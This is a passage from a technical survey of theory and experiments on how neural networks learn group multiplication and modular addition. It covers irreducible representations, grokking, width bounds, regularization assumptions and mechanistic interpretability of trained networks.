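Marchetti and colleagues trained quadratic networks to multiply two elements of commutative and non-commutative groups. The loss fell in steps, and the networks learned the irreps in the order given by the formula. But the researchers chose the templates to make the steps visible. The coefficients of higher-dimensional irreps were usually multiples of the identity matrix, the strengths of the irreps were well separated, and low-dimensional irreps were much stronger than high-dimensional ones. For templates like these, simpler rules such as "strongest first" predict the same order.

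The test on S_3 with a centred one-hot template is more informative, because both irreps have the same operator norm and the standard irrep accounts for four times as much of the loss as the sign irrep. A rule based on the size of the drop in loss would put the standard irrep first. The sign irrep came first for every length from k = 2 to k = 5, as the formula predicts, and the gap between the two grew with k. The growing gap is weaker evidence than the order, because the researchers also raised the scale of the starting weights from 2 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ at k = 5. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the small gap at k = 2 explains why earlier studies had trouble detecting a preference for low-dimensional irreps in standard training.

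This order is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that more neurons end up in higher-dimensional irreps. Most random starting directions lead to the standard irrep of S_3, but a few neurons that start near the sign irrep are enough to produce the first drop.

To check the alignment assumption, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's squared length lay in its strongest irrep during training. With smaller starting weights, neurons concentrated on one irrep quickly and stayed approximately aligned with it while the loss fell. On a cyclic group, networks with ReLU, tanh at k = 3 or GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) at k = 2 learned the irreps in a similar order to the polynomial networks. Networks with tanh at k = 2 or GELU at k = 3 learned several irreps at roughly the same time. The Taylor series of tanh at zero has no z² term and that of GELU has no z³ term, so the last two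 networks lack the product that the theory depends on.

### The predicted width in 2,205 runs

A larger experiment tested the width formula on cyclic groups with centred one-hot inputs. One network was trained for each of the 2,205 combinations of 21 group sizes (2 to 22), 21 widths (18 to 378) and five sequence lengths (2 to 6). Training used the Adam optimizer with batches of 1,000 random sequences and stopped when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps.

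Marchetti and colleagues compared the final losses with the line (k + 1) 2^(k−1) ⌊|G|/2⌋ and found the scaling consistent with it. Networks somewhat below the line often reached a low loss with partial solutions, but their training tended to be unstable. A caption calls the line a lower bound on the width, but the theorem shows only that this width is sufficient. The grid tests the exponential growth less thoroughly at long lengths, because at k = 5 the line lies within the tested widths only for groups of up to seven elements, and at k = 6 only for groups of two or three. One-hot inputs tie all the frequencies (apart from p/2 when p is even), so these runs don't test the order of learning.

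### Recurrent and deep networks

In principle, depth removes the need for exponential width. Marchetti and colleagues reuse the weights of a two-layer network that multiplies two group elements. A recurrent network can multiply the running product by one new element at each step, and a deep network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes about log₂ k layers for a sequence of k elements. The recurrent network needs a width of at most about |G|^(3/2), whatever the length of the sequence, and the deep network needs the same width for each pair. In both, the matrix that connects one multiplication to the next mixes only neurons of the same irrep. Both solutions are built by hand, and no theorem shows that gradient descent finds them. The only evidence from training is an experiment in which recurrent networks on the group Z_n × Z_n learned irreps one at a time and developed a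 connecting matrix with approximately this block structure.

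## Training on part of the table: generalization and delayed generalization

Most of the theorems that explain irreps in trained weights assume that the network trains on every pair (a, b). These include the margin theorems of Morwani and colleagues and the proof by He and colleagues that gradient flow drives each neuron to a single irrep. These theorems explain the features but not generalization, because no unseen pairs remain. A network that memorizes every answer is as accurate on the full table as one built from waves. If only part of the table were used for training, the memorizing network that Morwani and colleagues constructed would give every candidate answer a score of 0 for each unseen pair.

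The proofs also rely on having all the pairs. A neuron's contribution to the correct answers splits by irrep because the orthogonality relations sum over the whole group. Summing over only some of the pairs leaves terms that mix irreps.

A theory of training on part of the table also has to explain why the network first fits the training pairs without generalizing, and what then changes so that its accuracy on unseen pairs rises. This late rise is called grokking.

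### Fixed features need a constant fraction of the table

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute the first phase to the kernel regime. A wide network with ordinary starting weights can fit its training data while its weights hardly change. It then behaves like a regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x'), which is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the inputs x and x'. Its prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of K(x, x_i) over the training examples x_i. The starting weights determine the kernel, so the network learns no new features.

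Mohamadi and colleagues study addition modulo p with the quadratic network, both as classification and as regression. In classification, each example is one of the p² pairs (a, b). In regression, each example is one of the p³ triples (a, b, c), with target p if c = a + b and 0 otherwise. For regression, they prove that a width of about n/p, up to a logarithmic factor, lets the kernel fit any consistent labels on n random triples. But unless n is at least a constant fraction of p³, the kernel's expected squared error over all triples is at least half that of always answering 0. For classification, the kernel needs a constant fraction of the p² pairs to generalize.

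Schur's lemma gives a short argument for this. One-hot inputs do not indicate which numbers are neighbours, so a kernel from random starting weights does equally well, on average, on every table obtained by separately renaming the values of a, b and c. With n training triples, its predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions that does not depend on the labels. After subtracting 1, the target averages to zero over each of the three variables. The functions with this property form an irrep of the group of renamings, with dimension (p − 1)³. The renamed tables therefore spread evenly over this irrep, and an n-dimensional space captures at most a fraction n/(p − 1)³ of their squared length on average.

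Each pair counts as p triples. For p = 113 and training on 30% of the pairs, the kernel's squared error is at least 69% of that of a constant guess. Accuracy could still be high, because the correct answer can get the highest score even when the scores are much too small. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open the problem of bounding accuracy.

### Networks with small weights need fewer examples

They then show that networks outside the kernel regime can generalize from less data if their weights are small. They measure the weights' size by the L_∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any weight, because earlier work suggests that the Adam optimizer implicitly limits this norm.

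| Version | All examples | Needed in the kernel regime | Enough for small weights, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | a constant fraction of p³ | p² |
| Classification | p² | a constant fraction of p² | p^(5/3) |

The regression bound covers every network of width at least 8p that fits the training triples exactly with an L_∞ norm within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The classification bound covers networks of width proportional to p that answer every training pair correctly and have nearly the largest possible margin at fixed L_∞ norm. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21% of the table, but the bound has unspecified constants, so this figure is not a prediction.

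For regression, the proof bounds the number of different functions that networks with small weights can compute, then shows that one such network solves the task exactly. This network consists of waves and has 8p neurons, with no weight larger than 1. The bound applies to any solution with small weights, whether or not it consists of waves.

The kernel bound applies to gradient descent while training stays close to the kernel regime. The bounds for small weights apply to any solution with small weights, however the network reached it. In experiments with a small L_∞ penalty, gradient descent found networks whose largest weight did not grow with p. Mohamadi and colleagues also argue that, given enough data, the theorem of Lyu and Li guarantees that gradient descent eventually generalizes. But that theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the Euclidean-norm margin problem, not a near-maximal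 margin for the L_∞ norm.

Their measurements support the proposed timing. The kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. A one-layer transformer showed the same pattern. Smaller starting weights narrowed or closed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training. This agrees with the theory of small initialization, in which a network must grow features before it can fit anything.

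### Three stages and an energy function

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) tracks the gradient that reaches the hidden layer of a two-layer network trained with squared error, and divides training into three stages.

1. In lazy learning, the output layer fits the training pairs using the hidden layer's random features.
2. In independent feature learning, each hidden neuron changes as if the others did not exist.
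3. In interactive feature learning, the neurons influence one another.

Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, connects the first two stages. It keeps the output layer from fitting the labels perfectly, and the remaining error sends a gradient to the hidden layer. For a wide network with random hidden weights, this gradient is proportional to the weight decay when the decay is small. It makes each neuron climb the energy

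E = ½ Σ (Σ (activation − mean activation))²,

where the outer sum runs over the possible answers h and the inner sum over the training pairs whose product is h. The energy is large if the neuron's activation depends on the answer.

On the full table with quadratic neurons, the terms u(a)² and v(b)² contribute equally to every answer and drop out, leaving

E = 2 Σ (Σ u(a) v(a⁻¹h) − mean)²,

with the outer sum over h and the inner sum over a. This is twice the square of the largest three-way product Σ u(a)v(b)w(ab) that any output vector w of length 1 with entries summing to zero can reach. The same penalty for mixing irreps therefore applies, and the local maxima lie in single irreps. If u and v together have length 1, the energy at the maximum is |G|/(2Cd), which for S_3 is 3 at the sign irrep and 1.5 at the standard one. Tian's theorem gives a quarter of this value. The group Z_2 confirms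 the larger one, since u = v = (½, −½) has energy 1 by the definition and the theorem gives ¼. The comparison between irreps does not change.

Tian also states that v(b) = ±u(b⁻¹) at every maximum, but this leaves out some maxima in Z_p, where shifting the phases of u and v independently does not change the energy. The network needs these other maxima because the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) requires both cos(2πk(a + b)/p) and the matching sine, and neurons that satisfy Tian's equation can produce the cosine but not the sine. Tian notices that real weights of this form cannot reproduce the target and relies on the third stage to adjust them.

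### How many pairs preserve the maxima

If some pairs are missing, the energy changes. Tian proves that the local maxima for an irrep of dimension d survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number n of random training pairs is at least a constant times

d² |G| log(|G|/δ).

For addition modulo p, the number of training pairs therefore has to grow like p log p, slower than the p^(5/3) rate of Mohamadi and colleagues. For S_5, the threshold for the six-dimensional irrep is 36 times that for the sign irrep. In experiments on cyclic groups and their products, the fraction of the table needed for generalization fell as the group grew, close to the predicted curve log|G|/|G|.

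For their threshold, Mohamadi and colleagues bound the errors of a fitted network, whereas Tian's threshold only ensures that the useful maxima exist. Other maxima that memorize the training pairs may exist alongside them. When trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 127, Adam reached waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 it reached a solution that had much higher energy and did not generalize. Tian suggests that larger steps carry the weights out of the region that leads to the waves.

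In the third stage, neurons with similar activations push each other apart. Once the hidden layer has learned some of the irreps, the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones. Similarly, in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, each learned frequency disappears from the utility of the dormant neurons.

Tian derives the energy from the gradient, so the analysis covers training as well as minimizers. But it relies on approximations, including the assumption that the hidden layer stays nearly random until the output layer has settled, and it does not predict how long each stage lasts.

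Weight decay is sufficient for generalization but not necessary. Networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 71 generalized late with a weight decay of 0.0002 and not at all without it. But Gromov's networks grokked without regularization, although an early blog post that Gromov discusses argued that it was required. In Tian's analysis, the hidden layer also receives a useful gradient early in training, before the output layer has fitted the data, and a large learning rate can make enough use of this gradient that weight decay is not needed.

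### How long the delay lasts

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also divides grokking into three stages, but in its account hidden features already form during memorization, whereas in Tian's the hidden layer stays nearly random. The paper trains mainly on the complete table, where the frequencies within each neuron compete and the one with the best starting size and phase comes to dominate. When pairs are missing, the paper reports empirically that a perturbed version of this competition memorizes the training data, and that weight decay then removes the leftover noise and refines the features over two further stages.

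In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the delay in generalization. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, let Λ be the strength of the kernel along some direction of the target, and λ the weight decay in suitable units. If the kernel stays fixed, a fraction 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) of the target in that direction remains unfitted. This fraction is about 2% when Λ = 100λ and half when Λ = 2λ.

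This leftover error then changes the kernel. Let y be the size of the target along one wave direction and a the strength with which the error feeds back into the kernel. Pracher and colleagues obtain

dΛ/dt = 2λ (a y/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

When λ is small, the bracket hardly depends on it, so Λ grows at a speed proportional to λ. The number of training steps before generalization is then proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). The researchers confirmed this scaling on modular addition by testing an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays for a two-layer network and a 42 × 45 grid for a transformer.

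The formula treats one wave direction in isolation, assumes a is positive and roughly constant, and replaces the test accuracy with a threshold on Λ. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with fixed features can show the same scaling, so the timing alone is not evidence of feature learning. They also note that no rigorous analysis had connected grokking to the move from fixed to learned features. Their account is quantitative, but because of these approximations it does not yet prove that gradient descent on a partial table ends in waves.

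### Building exact solutions from partial ones

The algebra of exact solutions describes possible end points of training. In the 2025 conference paper *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian studies quadratic networks for commutative groups with the squared loss on the full table. If a neuron has a single frequency, its waves u, v and w have complex coefficients α, β and γ, with the sign of the frequency reversed for w. The loss depends on the weights only through sums, over all neurons, of products of three such coefficients. It is zero if, for every frequency, the sum of αβγ equals 1 and all the other sums are zero.

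Tian defines addition and multiplication of networks. Adding two networks puts their neurons side by side, which adds their sums. Multiplying them creates a neuron for every pair of neurons, one from each network, and the new neuron's coefficients are the products of the pair's coefficients. This multiplies the sums, so an unwanted sum that is zero in either network is also zero in the product. With these operations the networks form a commutative semi-ring, an algebraic system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction.

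For example, let ω = e^(2πi/3). Network A has three neurons, with coefficients (1, 1, 1), (ω, ω, ω) and (ω², ω², ω²), and network B has two, with coefficients (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). A bar marks the complex conjugate.

| Sum over neurons | Network A | Network B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβγ (wanted) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ᾱβγ, αβ̄γ, αβγ̄ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ᾱαγ, β̄βγ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ααγ, ββγ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
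| ᾱᾱγ, β̄β̄γ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither A nor B solves the task. Their product has six neurons, and dividing every coefficient by the cube root of 6 makes the wanted sum equal to 1. For a cyclic group with an odd number p of elements, adding these scaled products for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives an exact solution with 3(p − 1) neurons.

Four neurons per frequency are almost enough, but they leave an offset in the scores that is the same for every input pair. A single six-neuron group with adjusted output weights can cancel the offsets of all the other frequencies, which brings the total to 2p neurons, or 254 instead of 378 for p = 127.

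Weight decay favours solutions with few neurons. If N identical neurons replace one neuron, each needs N^(−1/3) times the original norm for their combined output to stay the same, so the sum of the squared norms grows by a factor of N^(1/3). The L_{2,3} norm used by Morwani and colleagues does not penalize this splitting.

To compare this algebra with training, Tian trained networks of 512 neurons with Adam, squared error and weight decay on 90% of the table. About 95% of the neuron groups, one group per frequency, factored into smaller networks as predicted. Of those that factored, about 98% matched a predicted form:

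| p | Four neurons | Six neurons, predicted forms | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 71 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 127 | 83% | 16% | 1% |

The match is close, but training does not find the smallest solution. For p = 127, a single group of six neurons at one of the 63 frequencies would be enough, but the trained networks had about ten groups.

These constructions describe minimizers of the loss but do not show that gradient descent reaches them. The same algebra yields a memorizing solution with p² neurons. Tian proves that if one exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another network, a path of zero loss connects the two solutions, so weight decay could move the larger network towards the smaller one. It remains open whether such a path leads from the memorizing solution to one with fewer neurons.

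## What each theorem assumes about activation, width, loss and regularization

The table below compares the different assumptions behind four groups of results that explain why irreps appear in a network's weights. "Invariance" is the theorem in *Harmonics of Learning*. "Margin" covers the theorems of Morwani and colleagues on group composition, and "Vanishing weights" covers the results of Marchetti and colleagues on products of k elements. "Small outputs" is a theorem of He and colleagues about neurons whose weight vectors start in random directions and keep length 1. With probability one, gradient flow on an approximate loss drives each of these neurons to a single irrep with rank-one coefficients.

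| | Invariance | Margin | Vanishing weights | Small outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | any, if the network has unitary symmetries | square | polynomial of degree k | square |
| Width | any | at least 4(p − 1) for Z_p, 2 Σd³ for other groups | (k + 1) 2^k Σd^(k+1) is enough for an exact solution | any |
| Loss | none | cross-entropy | squared error | cross-entropy, to first order in the scores |
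| Regularization | none | L_{2,3} penalty that shrinks to zero | none | none, but weight vectors keep length 1 |
| Initialization | none | none | all weights shrink to zero | random directions, small fixed output scale |
| Input encoding | any complex signal | one-hot | shifted copies of a template | one-hot |
| Data | every signal | all pairs | all sequences of length k | all pairs |
| Groups | all finite groups | Z_p for odd primes p; groups with real irreps that meet a condition on characters | all finite groups | all finite groups |

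The invariance theorem needs few other assumptions because it assumes the network is already invariant. In the other three theorems, some assumptions only simplify the proof, while others affect which weights the network learns.

### Activation

For any activation σ, σ(u_a + v_b) is the sum of a part that depends only on a, a part that depends only on b, and a joint part that depends on both. If w sums to zero, only the joint part affects the average score of the correct answer. For the square activation, the joint part is 2u_a v_b. A linear activation has no joint part, and the linear networks that Marchetti and colleagues trained failed to learn the task.

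For a smooth activation and small weights, the joint part is σ''(0) u_a v_b plus smaller terms, by Taylor expansion. The coefficient σ''(0) is 2 for the square, about 0.80 for GELU and 0 for tanh. A GELU neuron initialized with small weights therefore behaves much like a quadratic one early in training.

ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, but it equals z/2 + |z|/2, so its joint part comes from the absolute value. Suppose that both input vectors are the same wave with phase φ, and write α and β for the angles of a and b. Then

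|cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ)| = 2 |cos((α − β)/2)| · |cos((α + β)/2 + φ)|,

and the last factor expands to

2/π + (4/(3π)) cos(α + β + 2φ) − (4/(15π)) cos(2α + 2β + 4φ) + …

The second term is a wave in a + b, which the task requires. An output wave with phase 2φ selects it, and averaging over neurons with different φ removes the rest. The square yields the same wave, multiplied by cos²((α − β)/2) instead of |cos((α − β)/2)|.

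The ReLU series also contains weaker waves at multiples of the frequency, the first with a fifth of the amplitude, so a ReLU neuron can make some use of weights at other frequencies. This may be why Morwani and colleagues found their ReLU neurons less concentrated on one frequency than their quadratic neurons.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a direct test. The researchers trained 512 ReLU neurons on the full table for addition modulo 23, then replaced the activation without retraining:

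| Activation at test time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| Absolute value, z² | 0.000 | 100% |
| z⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| z⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| e^z | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| log(1 + e^(2z)) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| z | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| z³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3%. The paper concludes that the weights rely on the even part of the activation.

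The cubic activation has a joint part, 3u_a²v_b + 3u_a v_b², but it doesn't work with these weights. If both input waves advance by half a turn, u_a + v_b changes sign, and so does any odd function of it, while the angle α + β advances by a full turn and so is unchanged. Positive and negative responses therefore cancel for each value of a + b, except for a small error because the number of inputs is finite.

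This test used one set of trained weights, so it does not show what a network with an odd activation would learn from scratch. The tanh networks of Marchetti and colleagues give better evidence on that question, since they learned several irreps at roughly the same time on products of two elements. Marchetti and colleagues leave open how the networks did this, but the cubic term suggests one possibility. If u has frequency ζ, then u_a² contains a wave of frequency 2ζ, so a neuron with two frequencies, ζ in u and 2ζ in v and w, can raise the score of the correct answer.

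For two inputs, assuming the activation is exactly a square only makes the proof easier, but single-frequency neurons need an activation with a nonlinear even part.

### Width

For addition modulo 71, the margin theorem requires 280 neurons, or eight for each of the 35 frequencies. The exact solution of Marchetti and colleagues for k = 2 requires 210, or six for each frequency. The gap comes from how the researchers built their examples. For one frequency, take six neurons of equal amplitude with these phases:

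u: θ, v: θ + πs, w: 2θ + πs, for θ = 0, 2π/3, 4π/3 and s = 0, 1.

Summing over the two values of s cancels the squared terms, and summing over the three values of θ then leaves only 3 cos(α + β − γ), where γ is the angle of c. All six neurons satisfy the phase rule of the margin theorem, so a network of 210 such neurons also reaches the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues use the width only to guarantee that a network with the largest margin exists, so their theorem holds for any width of at least 3(p − 1) neurons. Tian's exact solution for squared error needs only 2p neurons, or 142 here, but some of its output vectors mix frequencies, so it does not have the largest margin.

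For groups with real irreps, the two general formulas differ by a factor of six:

| Group | Margin theorem, 2 Σd³ | General formula for k = 2, 12 Σd³ |
|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 18 | 108 |
| S_4 | 126 | 756 |
| S_5 | 1,190 | 7,140 |

The smaller number is enough for both purposes if the activation is a pure square, because the general formula also covers other polynomials and complex irreps.

The minimum width also depends on the goal. One frequency is enough for correct answers modulo 71, but the six neurons that represent it remove only 1/35 of the starting loss under squared error. Marchetti and colleagues saw unstable training in networks narrower than an exact solution requires. They suggest this may be related to pairs of neurons that together approximate a gated linear unit, which is a linear function multiplied by a switch.

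*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares networks of equal width, some with fewer frequencies or unevenly spread phases. The smallest gap between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one was largest in the network that used all frequencies and evenly spread phases. The comparison does not penalize large weights, and the result can reverse depending on which norm is used to measure them.

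### Regularization

The margin theorem uses the L_{2,3} norm, whereas standard weight decay penalizes the L_2 norm, which favours networks with few neurons. If N of the best quadratic neurons equally share an average margin that one could produce alone, the squared L_2 norm is N^(1/3) times as large, but the L_{2,3} norm is unchanged. Using eight times as many neurons therefore doubles the L_2 penalty.

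The theorem of Wei and colleagues holds for both norms, so under a very weak L_2 penalty the best weights approach the largest margin at fixed L_2 norm. But the certificate method of Morwani and colleagues cannot identify that margin. Whatever weights a certificate assigns to the inputs and wrong answers, some neuron of norm 1 has a weighted average lead of at least γ*, the largest L_{2,3} margin, because otherwise no combination of neurons could reach γ*. A certificate for the L_2 norm would therefore have a value of at least γ*, but the largest L_2 margin is smaller than γ*. This is because only a network with a single neuron has the same L_2 and L_{2,3} norms, and one neuron cannot reach γ*.

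We can still compare particular networks. The table shows three quadratic networks for addition modulo 113, each with six equal neurons per frequency. The five frequencies are those that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. The table gives each margin as a percentage of the margin of the network with all frequencies.

| Frequencies | Neurons | Margin at fixed L_{2,3} norm | Margin at fixed L_2 norm |
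|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 30 | 48% | 160% |
| 56 | 336 | 100% | 100% |

At fixed L_2 norm, the five frequencies give a larger minimum lead than the full set. The minimum lead cannot exceed the average lead, so no network of this kind with more than 21 frequencies can match the five. One frequency is far too few, so the best number of frequencies for these networks is between 2 and 21.

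This could explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay used so few frequencies. The ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies despite an L_2 penalty, but this doesn't contradict the explanation, because a ReLU neuron's output grows with the square of the scale of its weights, while a quadratic neuron's grows with the cube. If the output grows with the power ν, dividing one neuron's output equally among N neurons multiplies the squared L_2 norm by N^(1 − 2/ν). For ReLU, ν is 2 and the factor is 1, so spreading doesn't change the L_2 norm, just as it doesn't change the L_{2,3} norm for quadratic neurons. The ReLU network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained with the optimizer AdamW, also used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23.

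Additional layers raise ν. A ReLU network that also learns an embedding vector for each input has ν = 3, so the penalty for spreading is the same as for quadratic neurons. Attention layers add more factors, although softmax makes the scaling rule only approximate. This fits the finding in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that transformers used far fewer frequencies than simpler networks without attention.

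The evidence is only suggestive, because the transformers differ from the simpler networks in more than their scaling, Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, and none of the experiments described here changes the norm alone. A clean test would train the same quadratic network with cross-entropy twice, once with a small L_{2,3} penalty and once with a small L_2 penalty. If training finds the largest margin, the first network should use all frequencies and the second far fewer. The margin theorem's condition that every frequency appears would then depend on the L_{2,3} norm.

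### Loss

The choice of loss hardly affects the form of individual neurons, since single-frequency neurons appear with both cross-entropy and squared error.

The loss can, however, affect how many frequencies remain under weight decay. Neurons with different frequencies have orthogonal outputs, so the squared error of a network of single-frequency neurons is a sum with one term per frequency. The L_2 penalty is also a sum of this kind. With one-hot inputs on Z_p for odd p, the terms have the same form for every frequency. On the full table, the best network of single-frequency neurons therefore keeps either every frequency or none, depending on the penalty's strength, and weight decay cannot select 5 out of 56.

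Under cross-entropy, the benefit of one frequency depends on the others, because one frequency can separate the correct answer from wrong answers that another separates poorly. Once a few frequencies together separate all the wrong answers reasonably well, adding another only slightly increases the correct answer's smallest lead over a wrong one, while L_2 regularization on quadratic neurons still penalizes the addition. This suggests that a solution with few frequencies on the full table requires both cross-entropy and a norm that penalizes spreading across frequencies.

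He and colleagues use cross-entropy but replace it with a first-order approximation for small scores. They prove that, up to any fixed time t, the squared distance between the weight vectors under the exact and the approximate loss is at most

a (e^x − 1), with x proportional to a √|G| t / M.

Here a is the output scale, which stays fixed while the neurons align, and M is the number of neurons. The approximate gradient is proportional to a/M, so a neuron takes time proportional to M/a to align. Over that time x does not depend on a, while the factor a in front can be as small as we like. A small output scale therefore keeps the two paths close until the neurons are nearly aligned. But the convergence theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, which the bound does not cover, so the theorem does not prove that training on the exact loss converges.

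### Initialization

Under both small outputs and vanishing weights, the network initially outputs values close to zero, so the neurons do not influence one another. With vanishing weights, later neurons then learn irreps that the network has not yet learned. In the small-output setting of He and colleagues, training has two stages. The outputs stay small throughout the first, so what one neuron learns does not affect the others, and the irreps are distributed by chance.

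For commutative groups, He and colleagues prove that each neuron is equally likely to end up in any non-trivial irrep. With 210 neurons modulo 71, each frequency gets six neurons on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, and their phases are random. The exact solution requires exactly six neurons per frequency, with coordinated phases. A second training stage changes only the neurons' output scales, so it cannot correct the phases. Large width makes up for the uncoordinated phases because the unwanted terms average out. One of their experiments used 1,024 neurons for a commutative group with only 15 elements, or about 146 for each conjugate pair of irreps.

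Ordinary training does not fix the length of the weight vectors or freeze their directions. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, AdamW updated all the weights of the ReLU network together, starting from a standard random initialization that had been normalized. The neurons still ended up with single frequencies, aligned phases and similar amplitudes, so this outcome does not seem to depend on separating directions from scales, which makes the proof easier. The starting scale does change the course of training. Vanishingly small initial weights produce learning in steps, and a wide network with larger initial weights can fit its training pairs before it learns any features.

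### Group class and input encoding

The margin theorem for general groups assumes real irreps, but this restriction seems to have little effect on the form of a single neuron. The non-trivial irreps of Z_p are complex for odd p, but the best neurons for modular addition still have a single frequency. The theorem's condition on characters changes the result, since networks for S_6 with the largest margin must lack at least one non-trivial irrep.

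In the theory for vanishing weights, the template determines the order in which the network learns the irreps but not the single-irrep form of the neurons. The proofs for one-hot inputs and for templates both assume a fixed encoding and a separate weight vector for each input.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* drops the second assumption and gives both inputs the same vector, which is possible because addition is commutative. If every frequency has the same number of quadratic neurons with evenly spread phases, the score for c is proportional to

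−1 + (p/2) · [c = a + b] + (p/4) · [c = 2a] + (p/4) · [c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. The correct answer still wins, but the squared terms leave extra peaks at 2a and 2b. This halves the margin compared with a network that has separate input vectors and neurons of the same number and size. With ReLU neurons, the expansion above gives extra peaks a third as high as the main one instead of half as high. He and colleagues state the formula with extra peaks for separate input vectors too, but if the two input phases are independent, as they report, the terms that cause these peaks average to zero.

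### Learned embeddings and attention

A network can also learn the vectors that represent its inputs. If h_a is the learned vector for a and θ is a neuron's weight vector, the neuron receives the inner product ⟨h_a, θ⟩ in place of u_a. With at least p dimensions, such an embedding allows the same functions as one-hot inputs. With D < p dimensions, the embedding can supply at most D/2 frequencies if every neuron is an exact wave and each frequency occurs with several phases. The theorems about training and margins do not automatically apply, because the norm now applies to h and θ separately and gradient descent changes both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* allows a learned embedding in its definition of the network, but its analysis uses one-hot inputs.

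The four groups of theorems do not cover attention either. For transformers, Marchetti and colleagues describe a 2022 proof by Liu and colleagues that they can simulate any finite-state machine, including multiplication in any finite group, with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with sequence length. If the machine is solvable, which for a group means that it can be built from commutative groups, a constant number of layers is enough, but the network must be wider. S_3 and S_4 are solvable, but S_5 is not. These results show that suitable weights exist, but Marchetti and colleagues leave open when training would find them.

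## Irreducible representations or cosets: what trained networks show

Several teams have reverse-engineered trained group-composition networks. Most of these networks have ReLU neurons, learned embeddings and ordinary weight decay, and train on only part of the group's multiplication table. The theorems therefore do not strictly apply to them, but irreps still appear in their weights. Researchers have disagreed about whether the networks use the irreps or whether the irreps are a by-product of a simpler method based on subgroups.

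### Characters in networks trained on seven groups

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: the cyclic groups with 113 and 118 elements, the dihedral groups (symmetries of a regular polygon) for polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the symmetric groups S_5 and S_6, and A_5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. For each group they trained four networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers, with different random seeds. Their main example was an S_5 network with 128 neurons, trained on 40% of the pairs of group elements.

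They proposed that a network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score χ(abc⁻¹). One can test this using the scores alone. In the main S_5 network, the scores had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the character of the four-dimensional standard irrep, 0.51 with that of the sign irrep, and zero with the other four. The two characters together explained 85% of the variance. Replacing the scores with the approximation from these two characters reduced the loss on unseen pairs by 70%.

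The weights matched, with about 93% of the squared length of the input weights in the standard irrep and 7% in the sign irrep. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, seven to the sign irrep, and two never fired. Removing the part of the neurons' output that encodes ρ(ab) for the standard irrep raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Removing the parts that depend on only one input did not change the loss.

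The characters fit much less well outside the cyclic groups, however. In the one-hidden-layer networks, they explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the scores for the two cyclic groups, 49% to 57% for the two dihedral groups, and 35% to 85% for the three permutation groups. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate a matrix product.

Networks also varied in which irreps they learned. In 50 more networks trained on S_5, the most common outcome was two irreps, typically the sign and standard ones, but some networks learned different irreps or more than two. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the family of solutions is universal, but that the solution a given network learns depends on the random seed.

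### Cosets in the same networks

A subgroup H is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same product. Multiplying every element of H by g on the left gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. The left cosets split the group into disjoint sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets. In S_3, the subgroup {e, s} keeps corner 1 in place. Its left cosets {e, s}, {r, rs} and {r², r²s} contain the permutations that send corner 1 to corners 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Its right cosets {e, s}, {r², rs} and {r, r²s} contain the permutations that send corners 1, 2 and 3 respectively to corner 1.

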